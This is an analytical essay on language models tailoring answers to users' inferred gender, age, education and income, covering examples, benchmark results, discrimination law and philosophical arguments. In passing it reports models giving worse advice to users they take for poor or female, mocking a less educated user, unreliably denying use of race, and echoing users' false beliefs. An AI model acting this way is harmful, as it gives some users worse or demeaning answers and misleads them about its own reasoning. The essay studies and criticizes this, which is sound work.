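**Hair for a formal event.** A user named Maria asks how to style her hair for a formal dinner, and the model suggests an updo. It has inferred her gender from her name, and long hair from her gender. If her hair is long, it is hard to see how the guess puts her at a disadvantage, which discrimination requires. If it is short, she has to ask again. This is stereotyping that does little harm. The model would be personalizing if she had mentioned the length of her hair. Yang and colleagues use a similar question, about how to dress for a wedding, as an example in which the speaker's gender should matter.

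When LLaMa2Chat's representation of the user's SES was steered towards low, it answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. That answer failed all three standards and disadvantaged the user through the SES representation. Listing the cheapest fare first, by contrast, is personalization if the user has mentioned a tight budget, and statistical discrimination if the model has inferred a tight budget from the user's job.

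**Salary negotiation.** Suppose a model has learned that women receive lower offers than men for the same job, and it advises a woman to ask for $68,000 where it would advise a man to ask for $72,000. Even if its prediction about the offers is accurate, the advice disadvantages her because of her sex, just as an employer discriminates by firing a woman because women her age often take maternity leave. If the model instead suggests a lower salary because she has talked about job hunting, any discrimination is indirect. That still seems hard to justify, because looking for work does not change what a job pays. But if she asks how to respond to an employer who underpays women, she is requesting advice that takes her gender into account.

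**Symptoms.** Some causes of abdominal pain affect only people with ovaries, so an answer that ignores sex can be worse for everyone. The relevant fact is the user's anatomy, for which an inferred gender is only a proxy. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a user is male, and a dangerous condition explains this symptom in 5% of women and no men. The probability that the user has it is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

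or 1 in 200, which may well be high enough to justify a warning. A model that orders the possible causes by sex is using relevant information. One that leaves out the dangerous condition because of a guess puts the misclassified woman at a serious disadvantage.

A model that assumes a user is uneducated and replies in plain words has stereotyped them, but it disadvantages them only if the answer is also worse. The discrimination is then direct, because the model gives a worse answer based on the user's assumed education. If the model reacts only to spelling, it may instead discriminate indirectly against people with dyslexia or people writing in a second language.

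Yang and colleagues have an adult's voice and a child's voice ask how to buy stock. Their sample reply to the child explains that someone under 18 may need a parent to open an account, and offers to explain how. Age matters here because of the law, not because of a belief about what children like. An adult with a high voice would lose little from this reply, since it says only that the user "might be" under 18, whereas a refusal to discuss shares would leave that adult without an answer.

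### An attempt to measure the difference

Ambilduke and colleagues tested eight speech models with a benchmark that separates personalization from stereotyping. Under its rule, a model should use the speaker's age or gender when the user asks it to and ignore them otherwise.

To test for stereotyping, they played a model a spoken sentence and had it choose how the speaker would continue, with one stereotypical option and one that went against the stereotype. They began with an existing dataset and removed items that were ambiguous or confused two attributes, which left 242 of 489 items for gender and 67 of 106 for age. The score is equivalent to

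score = 2 × the smaller of the two percentages,

so an even split scores 100 and a model that always chooses the stereotype scores 0. In one condition, the model had only the voice to go by. In another, the prompt also stated the speaker's age or gender. The table gives the results for elderly speakers in four of the models.

| Model | Elderly voices it classified correctly | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age also stated |
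|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral may have treated speakers evenly when given only the voice just because it couldn't detect their age. Qwen3-Omni usually could, but age had little effect on its answers until the prompt stated it, and then its score fell from 92 to 29. This is further evidence that results for stated attributes don't carry over to inferred ones. The models behaved similarly when given a transcript instead of the recording, so most of the stereotyping seems to come from the underlying language model.

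In the test of personalization for gender, models were told to take the speaker's voice into account when choosing between options such as a men's and a women's bicycle saddle. When the voice was the only clue to gender, they chose correctly for about 76% of women and 39% of men on average. They also chose the women's option about 70% of the time when they had no information about gender, which makes the 76% less impressive. When the prompt stated the gender, every model was right for at least 92% of women and 75% of men. The models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less, but this comparison covers only eight models.

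The rule about requests makes the distinction measurable, but it doesn't fully match the judgements behind the benchmark. Ambilduke and colleagues removed children from the stereotyping test because many of the items, such as one about enjoying a playground, seemed to them legitimate personalization, even though nobody had requested it. Their definition of age bias also excludes legal distinctions such as retirement age. An unrequested warning to a child about buying shares would therefore be neither stereotyping nor proper personalization.

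Asking for a personalized answer doesn't prevent stereotyping either. In the example, the men's saddle is 143 mm wide and the women's is 168 mm, to suit differences in sit bone spacing. A woman with narrow sit bones who asks for a recommendation based on her voice will be recommended the wrong saddle, and the benchmark will score that answer as correct.

The test for age has a similar weakness. When asked questions such as how muscles grow, the model answers in a playful style for children and a formal, expert one for adults. Most adults asking that question probably don't want to read about myofibrillar proteins, so a low score with adults may reflect a sensible choice of style.

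The stereotyping test also measures which continuation a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would advise a user to do. Even so, the benchmark combines two tests that most others run separately, and it would detect a model that avoids stereotypes only by ignoring users who want a tailored answer.

### What the law covers

Discrimination law covers far less than the philosophical definition because each law applies only to specified traits and dealings. The table shows how six legal provisions treat the four attributes researchers most often probe for.

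| Provision | Gender or sex | Age | Education | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2004/113, goods and services | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 9 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | Yes | No | A "specific social or economic situation" |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | Yes | No | Only income from public assistance |
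| US Fair Housing Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| US federal employment law | Yes | 40 and over | No | No |

EU Directive 2004/113 prohibits treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of sex. It also prohibits neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A companion directive from 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin. Both apply to services offered to the public, which seems to include a paid chat subscription.

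The 2004 directive's wording would fit quite well if women consistently got less complete answers than men. A single career list with nursing near the top would be much harder to call less favourable treatment. The directive also excludes education and the content of media and advertising, so it may not cover a tutoring chatbot. Under its preamble, differences in health care that result from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination, which suggests that sex-specific advice about symptoms is lawful.

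A user may be able to claim discrimination without belonging to the group in question. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the 2000 directive against racial discrimination. A similar argument might help a user whom a model has assigned to the wrong ethnic group.

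**EU data protection.** The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation, interests and behaviour. A saved note that a user is probably a retired nurse on a low income fits this definition well. It is less clear whether the definition covers activations that exist only while the model writes an answer.

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. This can include inferred information. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal their sexual orientation and so fall under the article. Article 9 does not list gender, age, education or socioeconomic status, but a company that stores guesses about these traits still needs a legal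 basis, and users generally have a right to see the stored data and have errors corrected.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An automated loan refusal would qualify, but ordinary advice rarely would, because it leaves the decision to the user.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the only provision in the table that comes close to covering SES as a whole. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that recognised signs of poverty in users and pressed them to take out ruinous loans could meet these conditions, but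 one that simplified its explanations for them would not.

US laws against discrimination in credit, housing and employment mostly bind lenders, landlords, sellers, employers and the businesses that act for them. A general chatbot that advises a woman to expect a high interest rate is not a lender. If a bank uses the same model to talk to applicants on its website, though, the bank is responsible for what the model tells them. Likewise, the law against steering home buyers by race could apply to an estate agent's chatbot that recommended neighbourhoods as the chatbots in Kantharuban and colleagues' study did. Employment law also covers agencies that regularly find jobs for people, which might include a job-matching service but probably not a chatbot that only lists career ideas.

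Federal agencies have recently withdrawn from enforcing rules against disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination. An April 2025 executive order made such enforcement a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to state that the act does not provide for disparate impact liability, effective July 21, 2026. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. That ban is the part of credit law most relevant to ordinary conversation, since a lender's chatbot could discourage someone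 before they apply.

Housing and civil rights groups are challenging the rule in court. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary*, the plaintiffs in the first case, filed in May 2026, did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a second case on October 29, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

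For now, a lender's liability under federal credit law may depend on whether its chatbot discriminates directly or indirectly. Suppose the chatbot steers applicants who mention dance class towards worse loans. If the model uses dance as a proxy for sex, the lender may still be liable. If it responds to dance for an unrelated reason and women merely mention dance more often, the CFPB's rule leaves no claim under that law. Lenders would be unwise to stop checking for such effects, because disparate impact claims remained available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the rule was issued, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Congress also wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal that provision.

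State law may cover ordinary chats more broadly. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to full and equal services in "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". It covers sex, race and primary language, so it could matter to second-language speakers who get worse answers. But outside disability cases, plaintiffs generally have to prove intentional discrimination, and it would be difficult to show that a company intended its model to give some users worse answers.

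## Arguments for and against letting answers depend on inferred attributes

A model that infers from "dance class" that a school-leaver is a girl could use or ignore that guess when suggesting careers. People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about which is right. Arguments on both sides often fail to separate the claim that an answer should fit the person who asked from the claim that guessing their gender, age, education or socioeconomic status is a good way to make it fit.

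### The case for adapting

The argument for some adaptation goes like this:

1. People differ in what helps them.
2. Good advisers adapt to these differences without being told about them.
3. An answer that ignores the differences is not neutral, because it fits the majority.
4. So it is better for answers to depend somewhat on who the user seems to be than not at all.

People differ in what helps them, and some questions even have different correct answers for different people. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the answer is brown, while "colour" would suggest a black and white ball. But the correct answer depends on which game the user has in mind, and nationality is only a clue to that. Most advice similarly depends on what the particular user needs. The dancer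 may need to know about shift patterns, training costs or how to become a choreographer, and none of those needs follows from being a girl.

Good advisers adapt without being told. A careers teacher who sees that a pupil looks lost will explain a term again without asking about the pupil's education. The teacher is responding to confusion, which is much closer to the pupil's need than any demographic trait. Few people would call it good advice if the teacher adapted to a trait instead and suggested nursing because the pupil is a girl. The teacher can also see at once whether the new explanation has helped, whereas a chat model may never get a second message.

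The claim that a supposedly neutral answer fits some people better than others has good support. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers had already been tailoring models to the small groups of paid workers, mostly in the United States, who rated the models' answers. The paper calls this a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the data. The paper also cites a system that described weddings mainly in Western terms when asked what a wedding looks like. A default answer may therefore fit a small group with influence over training rather than the majority.

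Developers have a reason to change a default that fits the wrong people, but they can do so without guessing each user's group. A model can describe several kinds of wedding or ask which one the user means. Jin and colleagues' general answer to the football question covers both kinds of ball in one sentence.

The argument therefore needs another premise, that guessing does more good than covering both possibilities. Some made-up values show when this is true. Suppose an answer written for the user's own group is worth 10, an answer written for the wrong group is worth 0, and a longer answer that covers both is worth 8. If the model is right about the group with probability p, guessing is better only if

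10p > 8,

so the model has to be more than 80% sure. If a wrong guess means leaving out a dangerous cause of a symptom, the wrong answer might be worth −30. Guessing is then better only if

10p − 30(1 − p) > 8,

which requires p to be above 0.95. If covering both groups would make the answer so long that it was worth only 5, and a wrong guess again cost nothing, any p above 0.5 would do. The case for adapting is thus strongest where mistakes are cheap and a complete answer is unwieldy.

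Guessing a user's demographics is only one way to fit an answer to them. Kirk and colleagues propose personalization that learns from each person's own feedback. They list assumptions based on demographics among its risks, because such assumptions put people into categories without their consent. Inferring someone's values from a few words carries a similar risk. They criticize an earlier system for taking "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence.

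### What personalization did for users over five days

The case for adapting also assumes that people are better off with tailored answers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chat model. The analysis covered 992 participants, who each talked to the model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of the participant's answers to a long survey about income, education, hobbies, values and much else.

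Participants rated the two personalized versions as more tailored to them than the ordinary one, by about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. But they did not find the personalized versions more useful, competent or appropriate, and did not feel closer to them. Participants found all three versions more useful and competent as the days passed. Without the ordinary version for comparison, the researchers might have attributed that increase to personalization.

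At the end of the first session, participants were less willing to take advice from the personalized versions, by 0.35 standard deviations for the version with memory and 0.41 for the one with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before any rapport has developed. This cannot easily explain the result for the version with memory, which had no earlier session to draw on. Both versions had the same instructions on how to personalize, and these may have made the memory version's advice less appealing. According to the fitted trends, about half of the survey version's disadvantage had disappeared by the fifth session.

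These results don't settle whether personalization helps, because the researchers measured people's attitudes and behaviour in the study, but not whether the advice was good or improved anyone's relationships. They also planned the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects. Other personalization methods may work better. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which users preferred models fine-tuned on data about users' preferences to both ordinary models and models given information about the user in a prompt.

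The study also covers only stated attributes, and Akbulut and colleagues note that their findings don't extend to inferred ones. They told the models to use the information provided and not to speculate further about the participant. If the models still inferred anything from the way participants wrote, they could have done so in all three versions, so comparing the versions would not reveal it. The study still gives some reason to doubt the case for guessing, because information that people had volunteered about themselves did not make relationship advice seem more useful to them, and a guess about their class or education is usually less accurate and less specific.

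### Wrong guesses about individuals

The simplest argument against using inferred attributes is about mistakes:

1. Models are often wrong about an individual user's attributes.
2. An answer that relies on a wrong guess is worse than one that relies on no guess.
3. So answers should not rely on such guesses.

Models do often guess wrong after a single ordinary conversation, as the tests on PRISM showed. Even an accurate guess about someone's group can be a poor guide to what that person wants. At the school where 80% of dancers are girls, suppose that 30% of girls and 10% of boys would welcome nursing as a suggestion, whether or not they dance. As the school has equal numbers of girls and boys, 20% of all pupils would welcome it. Among dancers, the share is

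0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26.

The inference about gender has raised the chance that the suggestion is welcome by only six percentage points, and certainty that the pupil was a girl would add only four more. The model would learn much more from one sentence by the pupil about wanting to work with patients.

But a wrong guess does not always make an answer worse. Suppose a model guesses that a user is a woman and adds a pregnancy warning to its advice on a medicine. If the user is a man, he loses a few seconds reading it. If the model instead guesses that the user is a man and leaves the warning out, a pregnant woman could come to serious harm. The best reply to the argument is that a model may add information based on a weak guess, but needs to be nearly certain before it removes any.

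Models' guesses may also become more accurate, especially if models can use years of stored conversations. The argument from mistakes would then be much weaker, and anyone who still objected to a guess that was right 99% of the time would need a different argument.

### Treating someone as a member of a group

One such argument is about what we owe to individuals:

1. A model that uses an inferred attribute treats the user according to what is typical of a group.
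2. We ought to treat people as individuals.
3. Treating people according to what is typical of a group fails to treat them as individuals.
4. So answers should not depend on inferred attributes.

The standard reply is that all prediction generalizes from other cases. If a pupil writes that they love looking after people, a model can suggest nursing only because people who write such things often like nursing. Liu and Liang (2020) argue that evidence that seems individual can be as statistical as a group average. When someone calls another person "sweetie", we conclude the two are a couple, presumably because people usually say this only to their partners.

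Defenders of the argument can accept this. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that the requirement demands respect for a morally important property of people, which he explains in terms of autonomy, and does not rule out generalizing from evidence. It is difficult to say which generalizations show a lack of that respect.

Munch and Knudsen compare several accounts of what it means to treat someone as an individual in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. In their example, a college admissions officer rejects an applicant named Muhammad. The officer takes the name as a sign that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and doesn't want to risk admitting a criminal. On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. The officer failed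 to do this because he could have read Muhammad's CV properly but didn't.

By Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, a chat model could use dance class as a clue to gender as long as it also used everything else the pupil had written. It might also have to ask about the pupil's preferences first, since the pupil can usually state them in one sentence. Eidelson objects that this account turns a particular way of wronging someone into a general duty to be careful with evidence.

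On Eidelson's account, the officer fails to respect Muhammad's autonomy, because it is up to Muhammad whether he commits a crime. Munch and Knudsen reply that we can violate people's autonomy without ignoring their individuality, for example by wrongly locking them up. They argue that treating someone as an individual means paying attention to their agency, so we should judge people on evidence of their own beliefs, desires and intentions. Women, for example, share no intention as a group, so a woman's sex alone is not evidence of what she intends.

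This helps to explain what is troubling about the dancer's career list. Suggestions of choreography and nursing both rest on generalizations, but choreography builds on the pupil's choice to take dance. A model that infers from dance that the pupil is a girl, and then suggests nursing, replaces that choice with an assumption about what girls choose.

The argument is much weaker when the relevant facts are outside the user's control. People don't choose whether they have ovaries, or whether their kidneys clear a drug more slowly as they age. A model that takes such facts into account doesn't disregard anyone's agency, though it risks making a mistake if it guesses sex or age poorly.

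### Assumptions that users cannot see

Another objection would apply even to accurate and relevant guesses:

1. People can correct an assumption only if they know that someone has made it.
2. A user who gets one answer usually cannot tell whether an inferred attribute shaped it.
3. It is unfair to base advice on assumptions that the person cannot correct.
4. So answers should not depend on inferred attributes.

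The two school-leavers would have to compare their lists, and even then they would not know whether the differences were due to chance. Asking the model may not help, because chatbots' denials of using race were unreliable. A user can ask for another answer, but has little reason to if the first one looks complete.

A fair reply is that we accept hidden assumptions from human advisers. A bank clerk who takes a customer for a student may explain overdrafts without saying why. Default answers also contain hidden assumptions, so a model that made no guesses about its users would still give them answers written with somebody else in mind. But a bias in a default that everyone gets is easier to expose, because one person can spot it and warn the rest. Finding a bias that depends on each user's cues takes many comparisons, which few users can make.

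Telling users about the assumption would not remove every problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia Moreau argues that people have a right to "deliberative freedom", the freedom to make decisions about their lives without always having to treat a trait such as their sex as a drawback. If pupils learned that mentioning dance changes the careers a model suggests, some might leave it out, even though they need a job that finishes before five. They would still have to plan around the assumption. Even so, the objection supports letting users see and correct assumptions more than it supports a complete ban on using them.

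### Small shifts across millions of users

Most of the differences between demographic groups that researchers have measured after real conversations are small. One argument holds that they matter anyway:

1. A popular model gives advice to millions of people.
2. Small differences in its advice can disadvantage the same group again and again.
3. Together, these differences can do serious harm to people who are already worse off.
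4. So even a small dependence on inferred attributes can be wrong.

Suppose a model's advice leads a million women to ask for $300 a year less than they otherwise would, and one in ten ends up with a salary that much lower. Those 100,000 women together lose $30 million a year, though no individual woman would notice anything odd about the advice.

On a related philosophical view, much of the harm of discrimination is cumulative, with each act adding a little to a group's disadvantage. A common objection is that one person's contribution may be too small to make any difference, which would make it hard to blame them for the total. This objection is much weaker for the developer of a popular chat model, whose training decisions affect all the model's answers and so may contribute a lot to the harm.

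The argument that small differences add up to serious harm across many users assumes that the differences mostly run in the same direction, and the evidence for this is mixed. Which group gets the higher salary recommendation can depend on the cue and on the model. If one woman gets a figure that is too low and another gets one that is too high, the average for women may hardly change, although both have received bad advice. Small benefits also add up, since a slightly better explanation could save millions of people some time. Because models have so many users, developers have good reason to measure small effects, but they can't know whether those effects do harm overall until they have measured them.

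### What makes unequal treatment wrong

Harm explains much of what is wrong with discrimination, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose the woman in the earlier salary example ignores the model's advice, asks for the same $72,000 as a man and gets it, so she loses nothing. In a similar case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer fires a woman because of her sex but hides his motive, and the firing still seems wrong even though she soon finds a better-paid job.

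Some philosophers say that the employer merely revealed a bad character, while others say that he wronged her by showing disrespect. On Eidelson's version of the second view, he gave her interests less weight than a man's when deciding what to do. This is hard to apply to a chat model, because it is unclear whether a model weighs anyone's interests, but it is easier to apply to the company that built it. Eidelson holds that respecting people as equals includes trying to find out what their interests are. By that standard, a company fails to respect women as equals if it has reason to suspect that its model gives them worse advice but doesn't check.

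T. M. Scanlon and others argue that whether an act is permissible does not generally depend on the reasons behind it, though Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination. Someone who applied the general principle to chat models could judge them only by the effects of their answers, without deciding whether anything inside a model counts as a reason.

Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Treating a woman worse because of her sex can convey that women matter less, given how employers and others have treated women in the past. Hellman adds that only someone with power over a person can demean them. Her view applies more clearly to Claude's mocking replies to a less educated user than to a difference in salary advice, because the user can see the mockery, but no one could find a demeaning message in the salary figure without comparing many answers.

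Critics of this view doubt that a demeaning message matters morally on its own. If a tourist unknowingly uses a slur, could not have known better, and hurts nobody, it is unclear whether the tourist has done anything wrong. A chat model may be like that tourist, but a developer who has seen the model's mocking replies and leaves it unchanged is not. Critics also question the condition about power, since a student can demean a classmate who has no less power. This objection matters for chatbots because they don't have a boss's power over their users.

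The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. If she is right, a model might wrong a user by encoding "this person is uneducated", even if its answer stays the same. But the model would need to have beliefs, and finding a direction in its activations is not enough to show that it does. Assuming that a user named Maria is a woman also seems to wrong nobody, so the claim is most plausible for beliefs that insult or belittle people.

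A more modest view is that holding a discriminatory belief makes someone more likely to act on it, and so puts other people at risk. This view applies more easily to chat models, because an encoded attribute that doesn't affect answers today might affect them after further training or in response to an unusual prompt, whether or not it counts as a belief. That risk is a reason to keep testing the model, but it doesn't show that the model has wronged anyone.

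These accounts can be compatible, since an answer can be both harmful and demeaning. For chat models, harm to users and carelessness by developers are the easiest grounds to defend, because neither requires a theory of the model's mind.

### Three moral questions and three case studies

Jin and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding when implicit personalization is acceptable. A developer first checks whether the model does it. In their terms, the user's background B has an effect on the answer Y if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

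P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

The "do" means the researcher sets the background instead of observing it, and P is the probability of each possible answer. The researchers could not set the background inside the model, so they changed only the cue and compared the answers. This comparison cannot show whether the model inferred anything about the user.

The developer then asks three moral questions, each drawn from a school of moral philosophy:

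- **Consequentialism**, which judges acts by their results: does the adapted answer do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- **Deontology**, which judges acts by duties and rights: does using the background break a law or regulation, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- **Contractualism**, which asks what people could agree to: would people accept this use after a public discussion, and have users been told about it and asked for consent?

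Jin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three case studies. The table gives their verdicts and the results as they report them.

| Case | What varied | Their verdict on adapting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about culture | American or British spelling and vocabulary | Good for the user | All seven models adapted |
| Writing essays | Standard American, African American or second-language English | Bad for the user | Only one of seven models, Alpaca, adapted |
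| Misinformation | Whether the user had just stated a true or a false belief | Pleases the user but harms society | Seven of eight models adapted |

The verdict on culture makes sense for factual questions, such as the colour of a football. But half of the 1,650 questions ask for opinions, including whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. If a model gives someone who writes "colour" the opinion most common in Britain, it assumes the user thinks like other British people. That could be stereotyping, and the benefit is much less clear than for factual questions.

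In the essay study, GPT-4 rewrote 518 exam prompts in African American and second-language English, and an automated scorer graded the essays the models wrote in response. Jin and colleagues report a disparity only in Alpaca, but six of the seven models have at least one p-value below 0.017, the threshold they had set for evidence of a difference. The differences did not consistently favour one group, since switching from standard to African American English moved GPT-4's and Alpaca's average scores in one direction and those of three other models significantly in the opposite direction. The study therefore does not show that the models other than Alpaca treated students equally.

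In the misinformation study, a user might say that the earth is flat and then ask whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered correctly 88.7% of the time when the user had stated a true belief, and about seven percentage points less often when the user had stated a false one. Letting that stated belief affect the answer to a question about something else involves an assumption about what kind of person the user is. Jin and colleagues describe a conflict between the user's satisfaction and the good of society, but a wrong answer about vaccines can also harm the user, even if the user likes it.

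The procedure is useful because it makes developers consider one application and one attribute at a time, so a model might adapt to spelling when describing sports but not when writing essays. But the verdicts in the case studies depend mostly on consequences and little on the questions about law and consent. The question under deontology is also too narrow, because people can have moral duties that no law enforces. In many countries, for example, a company could legally give worse explanations to people who seem poor. The procedure also includes no method for deciding what to do when the three questions lead to different answers.

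To stop a model from adapting when it should not, Jin and colleagues suggest hiding the user's identity in the prompt, rewriting the prompt in a default style, or removing the model's ability to infer the user's background. Removing that ability would also prevent acceptable uses. For example, a model that could not recognize British English could not use it to tell which kind of football the user meant.

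### From "the model encodes it" to "we may use it"

It is tempting to think that if a model already knows a user's gender, it may as well use it. When the evidence for this is a probe, the full argument is much longer:

1. A probe can predict the attribute from the model's activations.
2. The model has computed the attribute, so the probe is not just picking up the wording of the conversation.
3. The attribute is accurate for this person.
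4. The attribute is relevant to this request.
5. It is permissible to use the attribute here.
6. So the answer may depend on the attribute.

A probe result can show at most that the model has computed the attribute, and often it doesn't show even that, because the wording of the conversations may explain the probe's score.

A probe's accuracy is an average over the conversations in a test, so it does not establish whether an inference about a particular person is correct. Suppose a probe classifies 98% of men and 78% of women correctly. In a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 88%, which overstates its accuracy for women and understates it for men. All of these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the probe is for people who write differently from those in the test.

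A probe also cannot show that an attribute is relevant, because judging relevance requires knowledge of the subject the user is asking about. The probe might give the same reading whether the user is about to ask about a bicycle saddle or a tax deadline.

No measurement of activations can show that using an attribute is permissible. People often have to set aside things they know. An interviewer may correctly infer that an applicant is pregnant, but should not count it against her. Her pregnancy would be relevant if she asked which of the company's health plans covered maternity care.

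We don't need a probe result to conclude that an answer should depend on a user's attribute. If a user says she is pregnant and asks whether a medicine is safe, the answer should take her pregnancy into account, whether or not researchers can find a direction for pregnancy in the model's activations.

A different argument starts from the same probe result and reaches a more cautious conclusion:

1. A developer knows that its model encodes users' attributes.
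2. Encoded attributes can change answers in ways that harm users.
3. Users can rarely detect such changes, while the developer can test for them at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who has reason to suspect that their product harms people, and can check at reasonable cost, ought to check.
5. So the developer ought to check how the encoded attributes affect answers.

This argument requires much less of the probe. The inferred attribute need not be accurate, relevant or permissible to use, and an inaccurate guess gives the developer more reason to check whether it affects the model's answers. The developer needs only a well-founded suspicion that it does. The steering and ablation experiments support that suspicion by showing that directions linked to users' attributes can change what some models write.

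Robbani's results suggest that a high probe score is a poor predictor of where harm will occur, and topics alone can produce differences between groups. Developers therefore need to test the model's answers directly, including for attributes that no probe has found.

It makes more sense to base the duty on what a developer could reasonably foresee than on knowledge of the encoding alone. If only knowledge counted, a company could escape the duty by never training a probe. Developers have had enough published evidence to foresee that names, hobbies and ways of writing may affect answers.

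Some of these tests require developers to collect sensitive information about users, particularly if the aim is to find out how real groups fare, and developers might object to that. But OpenAI's test of names did not require the researchers to know any user's gender or race.

Jin and colleagues add that even if a model identifies a user's background without acting on it, someone could prompt it to use that background unethically. An ordinary test of answers would miss this, so developers should also try prompts that encourage the model to use what it has inferred.

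Developers should check for differences in answers, but they don't have to remove every one they find. For example, a test might show that a model mentions ovarian causes of abdominal pain more often to users it infers are women. That may be reasonable, but the developer should also check how often the model omits these causes when it mistakes a woman for a man.

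## Asking, inferring or leaving it out: who decides what the model assumes

A developer may find in testing that mentioning dance class changes the careers its model suggests to pupils. The developer then has to decide whether to have the model ask pupils about themselves, let it keep guessing, show pupils the guesses, or try to keep the guesses out of the answers.

| Policy | What it requires | What it costs the user | Who decides what to assume |
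|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A model that can tell when a missing fact would change its answer | An extra message and some disclosure | The user |
| Infer silently | Nothing beyond ordinary training | No effort, but no chance to correct a wrong guess | The developer, perhaps without having thought about it |
| Infer and show | A reliable reading of the guess and a way to change it | Attention and sometimes discomfort | The user, among the options the developer displays |
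| Try to ignore | An instruction, or an edit to the text or the activations | Answers that may miss relevant differences | The developer |

### Asking and guessing silently

A model that asks users about a demographic attribute doesn't have to guess it, but some people won't answer. In the made-up values used earlier, an answer written for the user's own group was worth 10 and a longer one covering both groups was worth 8. If the model asks first, users who reply can get the answer worth 10 and those who give up get nothing, so asking beats covering both groups only if more than 80% of users reply. The model can avoid this risk by giving the longer answer first and asking afterwards.

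What the model asks about matters more. Weeber and colleagues found that models often respond more strongly to stated attributes than to cues, so asking the two school-leavers whether they are boys or girls could make their career lists more stereotyped. A question about working hours, training costs or working with patients would be more useful and wouldn't tell the model their gender. Similarly, before advising on a medicine, a model could ask whether the user might be pregnant instead of asking for their gender.

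Asking also fails when people have a reason to lie. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version of a product can type a false date of birth.

Silent inference is the default. It has advantages, since a model can explain a term more simply to someone who seems confused without making them fill in a form. But users can't correct a guess if they don't suspect the model has made one. In the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues, eight of the 19 participants were surprised that the chatbot had a picture of them or that it was so accurate, although all 19 had used chatbots before.

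### Showing the guess

Chen and colleagues built their dashboard, TalkTuner, to study how people react to seeing what a model seems to assume about them. A panel beside the chat shows the probes' readings for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. All four start as "unknown" and change during the conversation. Users can click an arrow to pin an attribute at 100% or 0%. The system then steers LLaMa2Chat's activations to match and regenerates the answer.

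Each participant used three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, one that added the readings, and one that added both readings and controls. They asked for help with a different task in each, in random order: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip or designing an exercise plan. Participants thought aloud as they worked, filled in a questionnaire after using the ordinary window and the one with controls, and gave a short interview at the end.

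Participants strongly wanted to see the user model, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average, and rated the controls 6.00. They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary window. They did not fill in a questionnaire after the version without controls, so the ratings don't show how much people would value a display they could read but not change.

Five participants described seeing the guesses as "uncomfortable", and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their demographics for targeted advertising. Yet one participant said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it stay hidden. Another pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to correct the model by setting their own status to "low".

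The controls let people test the chatbot for bias by changing one setting and comparing the answers, and nearly half of them found some:

- One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days.
- A woman got better answers after setting her gender to "male". She said that before, "it felt like there was an extra filter over it".
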